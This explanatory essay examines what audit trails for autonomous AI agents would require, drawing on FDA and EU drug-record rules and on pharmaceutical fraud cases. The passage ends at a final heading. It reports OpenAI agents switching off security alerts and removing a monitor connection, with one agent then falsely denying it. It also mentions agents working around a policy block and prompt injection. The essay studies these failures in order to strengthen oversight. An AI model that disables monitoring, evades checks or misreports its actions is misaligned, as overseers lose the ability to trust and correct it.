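# What a trustworthy audit trail for autonomous AI agents would require

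## What is an audit trail, and what must one for an AI agent establish?

An audit trail is a protected, time-stamped record of actions and changes. It should let someone who was not there establish who did what, when and why, and whether anyone has altered the record since. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required audit trails for the drug industry's electronic records since 1997. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), the FDA's guidance to manufacturers, gives the example of a chromatograph, an instrument that separates a sample into its components so that a chemist can measure them. (CGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice, the legally enforced rules for making medicines.) The audit trail for one run should include the chemist's user name, the date and time, the settings that turned the raw signal into a result, and the details of any reprocessing.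 If the chemist reprocessed the data, the documentation should also give the reason.

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Companies now let agents send email, change databases and run commands on live systems, often with nobody watching. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) says such runs take thousands of tool calls over hours or days, and argues that agents fail mainly by taking a wrong sequence of actions rather than by giving a wrong answer. Anyone investigating a harmful run therefore needs to know the sequence of actions, and usually has to get it from records that the agent's own software produced.

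### One run of an agent

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained information the company should have kept private.

A language model only produces text. It cannot open a database or send mail, so the software around it, called the harness, does both. When the employee types the request, the harness combines it with standing instructions from the operator (the company or person running the agent) and a description of the available tools, and gives all of this to the model as input. The model returns text, often some reasoning followed by a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The first call might request one customer's record from the database.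 The harness checks the call against the permissions the operator has set, then runs it, refuses it, or holds it until a person approves. If the harness runs the call, the database returns the record, the harness adds it to the input, and the model produces its next step. The loop repeats for the outside service, the draft and the sending, and ends when the model returns an answer without a tool call.

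Several components have written something by then. The model wrote the reasoning and the tool calls. The harness wrote the transcript, a step-by-step record of the run that includes the inputs, tool calls, results and, if the operator keeps it, the reasoning. The database and the mail server may have kept their own logs, which would show when a query arrived or a message left, and under which account, but not what the employee had asked for. If somebody approved the email, the evidence is in the software that displayed the approval prompt.

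Where these records are stored depends on the design. The AI developer Anthropic first ran the harness, the log and the working environment for the model's code in a single container, a sealed-off unit of software, so when a container failed, the log was lost. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes Anthropic's newer design, which separates the three. The harness writes each event to a log outside both itself and the sandbox, the isolated environment where the model's code runs. Passwords and access tokens are also kept where the sandbox cannot reach them. The log is append-only, meaning the system adds entries without rewriting old ones. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, it holds every model call, tool call and result, so a whole run can be reconstructed from it. Anthropic gives engineering reasons for the change, chiefly crash recovery, security and speed, but a log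 kept outside the sandbox is also a better starting point for evidence than a file stored alongside the code the agent runs.

Even a full list of events may not show what input the model received when it acted. A long task can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, and the harness then replaces older material with a summary, or drops old tool results and reasoning. Suppose the customer's file contained a note reading "do not share" and the harness removed it before the model drafted the email. The log would still contain the note, so an investigator could wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it. To prevent this mistake, the log must also preserve the input as the harness assembled it at that step.

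### Logs, transcripts, reasoning traces and audit trails

Developers keep debugging logs to find faults. They choose what to record, change the format and delete old files to save space, which matters little while the same people write and read the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues criticize current monitoring tools for agents because the tools serve a cooperative operator and rely on internal logs that the operator can change. In a dispute over the email, the operator would be giving the customer it may have harmed a log that it could have edited.

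A transcript usually holds far more than a debugging log because it records one run from the request to the final answer. Even a complete transcript may be an ordinary file that anyone with access can edit.

The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. It forms part of the transcript if the operator keeps it, but it is a different kind of evidence from the rest. The model produces the trace itself, whereas tool results come from outside the model, and experiments are needed to test whether the trace reflects what actually produced the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning traces out of their recorder. They argue that traces differ between providers and between model versions, raise privacy and intellectual-property problems, and may fall under contracts that forbid logging them. Their system stores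 the action the model proposed, the checks on it, and what then ran. That is a defensible choice for proving what happened, but it leaves out the only record in which a reason for sending the email might appear.

An audit trail differs from all of these more in how it is protected and who reads it than in what it contains. A transcript could serve as an audit trail if its entries had reliable timestamps, later changes were detectable, and someone with no stake in the outcome could verify the timestamps and check for changes.

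### Three questions about an email

Nian and colleagues draw three questions from their example: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

To learn what happened, an auditor needs the details of each action. If a log entry records a database call without the query or the returned data, the auditor can tell only that the agent accessed the database, not whether the disclosed information came from there or from the outside service.

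Whether the email was allowed can depend on steps that don't show in the final result. In an extended version of Nian and colleagues' example, the agent first tried to send a different email, and a policy check blocked it. The agent then changed the content and tried again, and a human approved the second attempt. If the record shows only the database query and the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent worked around a block. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three findings: the system complied, it violated the policy, or the record is insufficient to tell. If the policy requires a person to approve outgoing email and the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot determine whether the system complied, however many other entries the log contains.

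Nian and colleagues' method covers only rules that a machine can check. They say it does not cover the rule that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer, which is close to the complaint in their own example. A good record could establish that a named employee approved the email after an earlier block, but a person would still have to read the email to judge whether it disclosed too much.

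Responsibility usually runs along a chain in which a user instructs an agent, the agent loads a skill (an add-on package of instructions or code), the skill calls a tool, and the tool contacts a service. Sometimes one agent hands the task to another, and a log may then record the agent that made the call but not the one that asked for it. Blame also depends on what the agent read. An outsider might have planted an instruction in the customer's file that the agent then followed, an attack known as prompt injection, or the employee might have asked for the disclosure. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore want each entry to identify the sources the agent had retrieved.

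Nian and colleagues also distinguish three similar terms. *Accountability*, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility for violations. *Auditability* means that the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible, and they divide it into five measurable conditions. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing the behaviour and judging it. An auditor cannot recover information that nobody recorded, so the operator settles much of what an audit can find before the agent starts. Accountability in this sense is narrower than in everyday use, because it ends with a finding about who was responsible and somebody else must impose any consequences.

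### Who might alter the record, and how an unaltered record can be false

The operator has the most obvious motive because it has to answer the customer's complaint. It also often controls the harness, the storage and the staff with access to both.

Someone who breaks into the machine may want to hide the break-in or blame it on the agent. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, such an intruder can edit, delete, or reorder log entries, or show different versions of the history to different people.

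A less familiar risk to an audit trail is the agent itself, since many agents can run commands and edit files, sometimes on the systems that monitor them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. In one, an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and it applied that instruction to the alerts. In the other, an agent migrating a program removed the program's connection to a monitor to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. Neither agent rewrote a stored log in these accounts, but both weakened the oversight of their work,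 which can leave investigators with less evidence even when an agent doesn't intend a cover-up.

A record can be false even if none of the three alters it after it is written. Cryptography can show that an entry has not changed since the system stored it, but not that the entry was true at that moment. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that once an intruder controls the machine, their recorder will protect false new entries just as it protects true ones. They also state that completeness is not among their goals, so a record can be intact and still omit an action that never reached the recorder. Even a flawless transcript of the OpenAI run would include the agent's denial, and would mislead a reader who relied on that alone. Only the record of the change to the program would contradict the denial.

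Drug inspectors have seen this problem in both paper and computer records. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) surveyed the FDA's warning letters, which are public letters that list a firm's significant violations and demand correction. It reports batch records signed by people who hadn't done the review, and entries for activities that nobody had performed. These records were false from the start, so nobody had to alter them afterwards.

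### Why drug manufacturing is a useful comparison

A patient cannot tell by smell, touch or sight whether a tablet is safe or will work. Testing is of limited help because it usually destroys what it tests. The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. Confidence in the other 1,999,900 depends on how the firm made them, and the evidence for that is largely the firm's own records, which an inspector may read long afterwards. By law, a drug made in breach of the manufacturing rules counts as "adulterated" even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

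The customer in the email case is in much the same position. The customer can see the email but not the run behind it, and the company that deployed the agent holds the account of that run. Drug regulators have decades of experience with firms that had both the means and the motive to falsify records, and they have settled on a list of qualities a sound record must have, known as ALCOA+. Alston & Bird report that a growing number of warning letters from 2014 onwards raised concerns about data integrity, the regulators' term for complete, consistent and accurate records. Some of those letters describe firms that had disabled their audit trails.

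The comparison fails most seriously over the author of the record, because the drug rules assume a human whom the firm can identify and the state can punish. The 1997 regulation *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* requires each electronic signature to belong to one individual, whose identity the firm must verify before issuing it. The firm must also have written policies that hold people responsible for what they do under their signatures, expressly to deter falsification. The FDA objects to shared logins because they make it impossible to tell who acted, and it suggests that firms remove those responsible for lapses from positions where they could influence the data again. In criminal cases, the FDA can seek fines and jail time.

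An AI agent can sign every log entry with a cryptographic key, but the signature ties the entry to the key rather than to a person. An operator can also run many copies of one model under a single account, which recreates the problem of shared logins on a larger scale. The threat of dismissal or prison can't deter software, so any deterrent has to reach the people who deployed the agent, set its permissions, approved the email or had the power to edit the log. The audit trail therefore has to identify those people as well as the agent.

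## What do drug regulators require of an electronic record?

In the 1990s drug makers wanted to replace paper batch records and laboratory notebooks with computer files, and the FDA had to decide when it could trust a file as much as a signed page. It set out its conditions in a 1997 regulation on electronic records and signatures, known as Part 11 after its place in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Other rules specify which records a firm must keep, and Part 11 applies when the firm chooses to keep them electronically.

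### The audit trail clause

Section 11.10(e), in the Code of Federal Regulations (2003), requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails". These trails must independently record the date and time of every operator entry or action that creates, modifies or deletes an electronic record. Suppose an analyst weighs out 50.1 mg of a sample, types 51.0 by mistake and corrects it a minute later. The software must log the correction without relying on the analyst to report it. The correction must not obscure the earlier entry, so 51.0 stays readable. The firm must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself and let the FDA read and copy it.

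The clause requires the time of each action but not the reason, and other parts of the rule cover the operator's identity. The firm must limit access to authorized individuals and check that each person has the authority to sign or alter a given record. Unless a signature uses biometrics, it needs at least two components, such as a user ID and a password. The firm must manage these so that misusing someone's signature would take at least two people working together. A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The software must also link the signature to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another.

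Part 11 also requires validation, which is documented testing that shows a system works accurately and reliably. The tests must also show that the system can reveal invalid or altered records. In its 2018 guidance, the FDA added that a firm should validate each workflow for its intended use. Even if a supplier has shown that its software calculates correctly, a factory's set-up of that software may still produce the wrong batch record.

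These requirements apply to what the FDA calls a closed system, where the people responsible for the records also control access to the computer. For open systems, where they don't, the rule adds measures such as encryption and digital signatures. Most laboratory networks are closed, so the firm under inspection usually runs the computers that protect the evidence. That arrangement makes it hard for one analyst to change a result unnoticed. It protects much less against managers and administrators working together, because section 11.10 requires no proof of integrity that an outsider could check without relying on the firm. An AI operator that stores its agents' logs on its own servers has the same weakness.

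### Why the FDA relaxed enforcement in 2003

Companies complained that Part 11 was expensive, discouraged new technology and did little for public health. The FDA responded with guidance, *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003). In it, the agency interpreted the regulation's scope narrowly and announced "enforcement discretion", meaning it would not normally act against a firm for breaching Part 11's own requirements on validation, audit trails, record retention and copying. It was more lenient still towards systems already running before 20 August 1997, when the regulation took effect, if they met certain conditions. It continued to enforce other parts, including limits on access, authority checks, staff training and the rules on signatures.

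The discretion covers only Part 11. The older manufacturing rules, which the FDA calls predicate rules, still bind every firm. They require firms to keep complete data from all laboratory tests, to document certain activities when they happen, and to protect backup data from alteration, erasure and loss. If an analyst deletes a failed test and keeps the passing one, an inspector can cite the firm for incomplete data without mentioning Part 11. In practice, the 2003 guidance let firms decide how much control each system needed, based on a documented risk assessment. For example, the FDA saw no need to validate a word processor used only to write procedures. It considered audit trails particularly appropriate where users create, modify or delete regulated records in their normal work, as they do in most laboratory software.

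Under the narrow reading, Part 11 also generally did not apply when a firm used a computer only to produce paper records and then relied on the paper. This exception was of limited use for many laboratory instruments, because the paper did not count as the complete original record.

Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA plans to amend 21 CFR Part 11 rules* (2003) reported that the agency expected to rewrite the regulation after re-examining it, but the overhaul never happened. The audit trail clause on the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, reads as it did in 2003, and the FDA still lists the guidance as final. The most detailed thinking since then is in guidance on data integrity, which applies to paper records as well as electronic ones.

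### The nine attributes of a good record

Regulators sum up data integrity in the acronym ALCOA, for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The "plus" in ALCOA+ adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. The FDA uses the shorter form and ties each letter to existing manufacturing rules. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also uses it, in MHRA's *‘GXP’ Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), and says that it expects the same of firms whichever acronym they prefer. (GXP is shorthand for the various "good practice" rules, from laboratories to distribution.)

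The fullest definitions are in *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (PI 041-1, 2021). It comes from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of medicines inspectorates. Technology Networks' *The Latest Regulatory Guidance for Data Integrity and Regulatory Compliance* describes it as "written by inspectors for inspectors". The table paraphrases the nine attributes and adds an example of each from a laboratory that tests tablets.

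| Attribute | What it demands | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies who or what performed a task, and who changed the record, when and why | Each analyst runs the chromatograph from a personal account |
| Legible | A reader can make out the record and understand it without ambiguity | An analyst corrects a written weight with a single line, so the old figure stays readable |
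| Contemporaneous | People or systems record events as they happen | The analyst enters the weight at the balance, not from memory at the end of the shift |
| Original | The firm keeps the first capture of the information, or a verified copy | The laboratory keeps the chromatograph's data file as well as the final percentage |
| Accurate | The record is true | The recorded weight matches the reading on a calibrated balance |
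| Complete | Nothing needed to reconstruct the event is missing | A sample fails, then passes a retest, and the file contains both results |
| Consistent | Entries follow a logical order and the same conventions | The time of weighing comes before the time of the test that used the sample |
| Enduring | The record survives for as long as the firm must keep it | The laboratory makes a durable copy of a printout on heat-sensitive paper, which fades |
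| Available | Those entitled to read the record can retrieve it in readable form | Years later, the laboratory still has software that opens the data file |

Software can enforce some of these requirements much better than others. A computer can reject anonymous entries and record when each entry was made. But if an analyst invents a weight and promptly enters it from a personal account, the false record is still attributable, legible and contemporaneous. The remedy is a second source, such as a balance that sends its reading straight to the database. When a result depends on a person's observation, as in a manual titration, MHRA similarly recommends that firms assess the risk and consider having a second person verify the result on the spot or capturing it by other means.

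Two definitions in PI 041-1 bear directly on AI agents. The definition of "attributable" allows a record to name a computerised system, rather than an individual, as having performed a task. The law firm Duane Morris, summarizing the FDA's 2018 guidance, mentions only data attributable to "a specific individual". An agent's log could meet the PI 041-1 definition by naming the agent, but it would still have to record who changed the log afterwards. The definition of "contemporaneous" calls for evidence of what was decided and why, including what influenced the decision at the time. An explanation written after an incident does not meet that standard. A reasoning trace is written at the time of the decision, but it may be inaccurate.

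### Why a printout may not be the record

The FDA uses the term "metadata" for the contextual information needed to understand data. Its example is the number "23", which is meaningless without a unit such as milligrams. For a laboratory result, the metadata can also include the time of the test, the user, the instrument, the identity of the material and the audit trail itself. A firm must keep the data together with whatever metadata is needed to reconstruct the activity, and must preserve the links between them so that somebody can match each result to its logs.

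The MHRA defines the original record as the first capture of the information, plus all later data needed to fully reconstruct the activity. A true copy is a copy that has been verified, by a dated signature or a validated process, to contain the same information as the original, including its context and structure. A firm may therefore discard the original and keep a true copy, on any medium. Whether a printout can be a true copy depends on whether the original was static or dynamic.

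A static record, such as a page or an image, is fixed, while a dynamic record lets the user interact with its content. A chromatograph, for example, produces a signal over time in which each substance appears as a peak, and the area of the peak shows how much of the substance is present. To measure the area, the software or the chemist first draws a baseline to mark the bottom of the peak, and moving that baseline changes the area. If a tablet may contain at most 0.5% of some impurity, one baseline might give 0.6%, so the batch fails, and a slightly higher one might give 0.4%, so the batch passes. A printout of the second version shows a pass. Only the data file, with its metadata, lets a reviewer redraw the baseline, see the earlier attempt and ask why the chemist changed it.

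The FDA accepts a printout from a simple pH meter, where the printout may be the original record, but not from an infrared spectrometer, whose data file the user can reprocess. The spectrometer printout may also omit the part of the spectrum that shows a contaminant. Similarly, a screenshot of an AI agent's conversation, or a summary of its run, may be entirely accurate and still omit the tool results and settings that someone would need to test another explanation of what happened.

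The FDA also wants laboratories to save chromatography data to durable storage after each step or injection, rather than at the end of a series, including data from aborted runs. If data sit in temporary memory first, an analyst can look at a result and alter or discard it before a permanent record exists, and an audit trail that starts only when the user presses "save" will miss the change. For the same reason, the agency objects to analysts writing readings on scrap paper and copying them into the notebook later.

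### Who may hold administrator rights

An audit trail offers little protection if the person who can change the system's settings also wants a particular result. A laboratory manager under pressure to release a batch might delete a file, turn off the trail, or set the computer's clock back so that a repeated test seems to be the first. The FDA therefore wants firms to assign the administrator role, including any right to alter files and settings, to people independent of those responsible for the content of the records. It also recommends that firms keep a list of who has which privileges. It objects to shared logins except for accounts that can only read.

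MHRA bars administrator rights for anyone with a direct interest in the data, including those who generate, review or approve it. PI 041-1 adds that quality-control supervisors and managers should not administer the systems in their own laboratories, and that the job should normally go to someone outside the quality and production departments, such as an IT administrator. If a small firm cannot spare anyone, PI 041-1 allows one person to hold two accounts, a restricted one for routine work and an administrator account for everything else, as long as the firm records and approves every action taken as administrator.

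This arrangement reflects how MHRA judges the risk to data, which depends on how easily someone could delete, amend or exclude them without authorization and how likely this is to be detected (quoted in Brennan, 2018, *Data Integrity*). An independent administrator makes tampering more difficult and more likely to be detected. However, the IT administrator has the same employer as the laboratory manager and may take instructions from the same director. The rule therefore guards against a conflict of interest within the firm, but leaves inspectors to address the firm's own interest in a favourable result.

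The EU's 2023 guideline on computerised systems in clinical trials, as quoted in slides from the Danish Medicines Agency (2024), says that ordinary users should not be able to deactivate the audit trail. If an administrator deactivates it, the system should automatically record this, and record when the trail is switched back on. The record then shows when the gap began and ended, and who switched the trail off.

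### What Europe's draft Annex 11 would add

The European rules on computers in drug manufacturing are in Annex 11 of the EU's GMP Guide. The current version, from 2011, tells firms to *consider* building in an audit trail, based on risk. In July 2025, European inspectors and PIC/S published a much longer draft, along with drafts of a revised chapter on documentation and a new annex on AI. According to ECA Academy's *Drafts of EU GMP Guideline Annex 11, Annex 22 and Chapter 4*, validation takes up the most space in the 2011 version, while the new draft gives the most space to security and to identity and access management, and audit trails are among its five largest topics.

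According to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*, the EU draft would make an audit trail mandatory for any system that controls a process or manages data. The trail would have to stay on and locked at all times, and the system would have to log any attempt to edit or disable it. Users would get only the access their role requires, and managers would have to review that access regularly. The draft text, reproduced in Part 11 Solutions' *EU Draft Annex 11*, also calls for each entry to show who made a change, when, and the old and new values.

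The draft is also stricter about recording why a user changed a record. The 2011 annex says that firms should document the reason, but they can do this on a separate form and may forget to do it. Under the draft, the software must prompt the user for a reason and store the answer. This makes the reason harder to leave out, but the user can still just type "error", so the reason's value depends on whether somebody later reads it and asks questions.

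Logging attempts to disable the trail would also work well for AI agents. One of the OpenAI agents described earlier switched off security alerts during a repair. A system built on the draft's principle would log that, whether the agent meant to hide something or had misread an instruction.

Neither Annex 11 nor the AI annex was final by mid-November 2026, so manufacturers still work under the 2011 version of Annex 11. The public consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then set a target of the last quarter of 2026 for both texts, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*, a summary of the agency's work plan. The news page that carries PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025) listed no adoption up to 12 November 2026. PIC/S revised its own GMP Guide in September 2026 but changed only an annex on reference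 samples.

### Draft Annex 22 and the exclusion of language models

PIC/S's new draft *Annex 22* covers AI models in "critical applications", those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are static, meaning they do not keep learning from new data while in use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. An image classifier that rejects cracked vials could meet both conditions if the manufacturer froze it after training.

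Under the draft, generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". This exclusion seems to follow from the requirement for deterministic output, since a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. An operator could freeze a model and turn off most of that randomness, but the draft makes no exception for such a set-up. Firms may use these models in less critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output suits its purpose.

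Because "critical" includes data integrity, the exclusion covers much more than machines that mix or test drugs. An agent that could create, correct or delete laboratory records would probably be excluded even if it never influenced a decision about a batch. The regulators with the longest experience of audit trails have proposed, for now, to keep such agents away from the most important records.

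The draft requires substantial evidence before a model it permits can be used. An expert in the process must approve a description of the model's intended use and the standard it has to meet. The firm can't set that standard lower than what the existing process already achieves. The final test data must be independent of the development data. If developers set aside part of a common pool for testing, they must never have had access to that part, and an audit trail must log who opened or changed it. During testing, the system should record which features of the data contributed to a particular decision. For the vial inspector, this could be a heat map showing that the model rejected the vial because of the crack rather than a reflection. The firm should also log the model's confidence in each result where applicable, and should consider having the model return "undecided" when confidence is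 very low. Once the model is in operation, the firm must assess every change to it and have a way to detect unauthorized changes.

Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that these tests fit language models badly. A manufacturer that buys a language model doesn't know everything in its training data, so it can't prove that the test questions weren't in it. The probabilities a language model assigns to words are not probabilities that a statement is true. Its explanations may be after-the-fact rationalizations. If regulators dropped the exclusion, they would need other tests, and anyone who wanted to use a model's stated reasons as evidence would still face the problem of rationalization.

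The exclusion may not remain in the final version of Annex 22. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reports that the draft drew about 1,300 comments. EMA's Brendan Cuddy told Cell & Gene (2026) that the drafting group would consider basing the test on a model's impact instead of its type. The agency then held a two-day workshop in June and July 2026 to hear from experts. The questions, published in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, included how reliably guardrails can prevent or detect fabricated data, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. Publication of Annex 22 has been delayed, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting two weeks before the workshop, list it for early 2027.

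## How were drug companies' records falsified, and how was it found out?

Six years before the FDA set its conditions for electronic records, it wrote a policy for companies that had lied to it. The policy followed a scandal over generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of brand-name medicines. To sell a generic, a company must send the FDA data showing that the drug is equivalent to the original, and several companies had rigged that data.

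### Switched samples and the policy of 1991

According to the FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), a House subcommittee began investigating generic manufacturers and FDA staff in July 1988. Investigators found that four FDA employees had accepted illegal gratuities from generic companies. By July 1991, they had also found that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications.

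The lawyer Swit (2017) traces the policy to the "Dyazide switch" and the "Maxzide switch", named after two brand-name blood-pressure drugs. In such a switch, the company gives the laboratory the brand-name drug in place of its own copy, so the test compares the original with itself. Every measurement in the record may be correct, but the sample is misidentified, and an audit trail would not reveal that. The FDA first investigated the gratuities and some questionable submissions, and those inquiries uncovered the wider fraud.

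The agency's response became known as the Application Integrity Policy. When a company's conduct raises serious doubts about its data, the FDA normally stops the scientific review of its pending applications until it has resolved those doubts. If an application contains fraudulent data, the agency ordinarily rejects it or withdraws its approval, even if the company offers correct data as an amendment. The company must submit a new application that identifies the false parts of the old one, and its most senior official must certify that the new one is true. The company must also remove everyone involved from authority over FDA matters and hire outside consultants to search for other wrongdoing. The FDA and the company receive the consultants' reports at the same time, so the company cannot tone them down first.

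### Testing until a sample passes

A company can also mislead with records that contain no false entries. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc* (1993), a civil case against a generic drug manufacturer, a federal court in New Jersey considered what a laboratory may do after a sample fails. The laboratory may be tempted to keep testing until it gets a pass. If a batch is so poor that it has only a 20% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one pass in *n* tests is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67% for five tests and 89% for ten.

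The court accepted retesting as part of an investigation into the first failure, but not as a substitute for one. It also considered averaging test results, which can hide a failure just as retesting can. Two samples with 80% and 120% of the intended dose average 100%, although neither has the right dose. Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms* reports that the FDA sent a summary of the ruling to its district offices and added the relevant parts to its guide for inspecting laboratories.

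A file that holds only the last test fails the ALCOA+ requirement that records be complete. An AI operator could mislead an investigator in the same way by running an agent ten times and keeping only the transcript of the run that went well.

### Failing results left on the computer

Able Laboratories, a generic drug manufacturer in New Jersey, passed several FDA inspections before its fraud was exposed, according to LCGC International (2025). The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Dilip Patel* alleges that the conspiracy ran from about 1999 to May 2005 and charges a quality-control manager with supervising falsification on instructions from superiors.

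FDA inspectors examined Able in May and June 2005. Their inspection report (FDA, 2005), which lists observations rather than final findings, compares failing results from the laboratory's electronic files with the passing results Able had reported. In a test of how much drug a tablet releases into liquid in a fixed time, a tablet of the heart medicine atenolol released 30.9%, against a minimum of 85%, and Able reported 102.8%. One sample of a painkiller blend contained 238.5% of the intended amount of an ingredient, and Able reported 103.2%.

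Analysts and supervisors turned failures into passes by swapping vials, altering sample weights and changing the settings that convert the instrument's signal into a result. A laboratory calculates a tablet's strength by dividing the amount of drug it measures by the weight of the sample, so recording a lower weight gives a higher strength. In one test, the analyst kept changing the weight until the result rose from 89.9% to a passing 95.9%. If nothing else changed, the final recorded weight was about 6% too low. In another test, somebody cut and pasted the headers on printed chromatograms to make the tests look sequential to a reviewer.

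Pasted paper records could pass review because Able's quality unit, which must approve or reject each batch, did not check the electronic data or the audit trails in the chromatography software. Some of the files that contradicted the paper records concerned results Able had sent to the FDA in 2002, so the evidence had been on the company's computers for years. According to LCGC International, the case taught regulators to distrust printouts.

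Accounts differ on who was to blame. According to Princeton Info's *Able Laboratories Turns Toes Up*, the company told the FDA that a group of supervisors and low-paid chemists had conspired to falsify tests. Its bankruptcy lawyer argued that management responded properly once it knew, because the company reported itself. But six former quality-control employees pleaded guilty, and Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007) reports that prosecutors cited their description of a "secret project" directed from the highest levels of the company. I would give the pleas more weight than the lawyer's account, since they are consistent with the charge against Patel.

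Able recalled all 3,184 batches of its products and withdrew at least five applications. RAPS's *Four Disbarred by FDA* reports that the FDA barred four people from the industry, including Able's former vice president for quality control, whom a court had sentenced to 18 months in jail.

### Tests with false dates

Drug makers set expiry dates through stability testing, in which they store samples at a fixed temperature and humidity and test some every few months to see how quickly the drug deteriorates. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* reports that the Indian manufacturer Ranbaxy ran some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA. It ran others on the same day or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. It also kept samples awaiting testing in a refrigerator that did not meet the required conditions. Even if the company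 measured every sample correctly, it could have learned little about shelf life, because the dates and storage were wrong.

The government learned of the problem from Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive who filed a whistleblower lawsuit, although the instruments' timestamps might have contradicted the reported dates. In the Associated Press article *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty (Update)* (2013), Thakur says the company knew of the problems and failed to correct them, which left Thakur no choice but to go to the authorities. Thakur's share of the settlement was about $49 million.

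Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty in May 2013 to seven felonies, including distributing adulterated drugs and making false statements to the FDA, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million, of which $150 million was for criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million was for civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). In August 2026, the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* still included Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib as subject to the 1991 policy.

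### Torn printouts and a cancer-drug shortage

On 22 November 2022, a quality-control officer at an Intas Pharmaceuticals plant in Gujarat, India, heard that FDA investigators inspecting the laboratory were heading for the balance room. According to the FDA's inspection report (2022), the officer rushed there, tore up printouts from a balance and another instrument, threw them in a bin and poured acid over them. The officer later admitted trying to destroy evidence of tests whose results had varied too much. An investigator found the bag of printouts hidden under a staircase, wet and smelling of acid. The laboratory's general manager misleadingly said that an employee had spilled acid and wiped it up with tissues.

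A truck full of rubbish bags stood about 150 metres from the plant, waiting for clearance to leave. Some of the bags held documents that staff had torn up by hand. When investigators pieced the scraps together with employees' help, they found that a senior officer had weighed samples from the same batches several times in about 45 minutes. The times on the slips did not match the usage log in the laboratory's computer system. Other scraps had informal notes about alarms in the production area, including a comment about a door stopper. The alarm system's audit trail contained no such comments, and staff had classified all the alarms as "non-critical".

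The investigators also recounted bacterial colonies on the plates that the plant used to check its air and surfaces. One plate had colonies on it, although an analyst had recorded "nil" and a second analyst had checked the count. The FDA later noted in a warning letter, *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited MARCS-CMS 652067* (2023), that Intas had reported no result above the limits in its cleanest areas for almost three years. Such a record is possible, but the laboratory's undercounting makes it suspicious.

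Intas had a data-integrity procedure, in force since July 2021, that required audit trails. Yet an inspector watched a production employee change the reported time of an operation in an electronic batch record before saving it. Quality staff could have compared that time with the one the system had originally logged, but they did not review the audit trails. An internal assessment in 2018 had found gaps in access controls, audit trails and protection against clock changes, and the company had no record of closing them. The FDA had cited similar problems in 2019.

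On 1 June 2023 the FDA put the plant on an import alert, which allows it to refuse the plant's products at the border. By then patients faced a shortage of the chemotherapy drugs cisplatin and carboplatin. In BioSpace's *Cancer Drug Manufacturer Intas Slapped with FDA Warning Letter*, Erin Fox of the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists says that Intas had supplied about half of the cisplatin and carboplatin in the United States, and she thought the plant's closure could have contributed greatly to the shortage. So many patients depended on Intas that the FDA could hardly enforce a full ban. It exempted both drugs from the import alert, subject to conditions, and had already turned to a Chinese manufacturer for more cisplatin.

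Further inspections found more falsification. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Finds Poor Data Integrity At Second Intas Plant* reports that machines counted particles in vials, and workers then changed the reports so that failing batches could be exported. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again warns drug facility where workers poured acid on quality data*, the FDA described an "egregious pattern" of altered defect counts going back to 2021.

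### Changes beneath the audit trail

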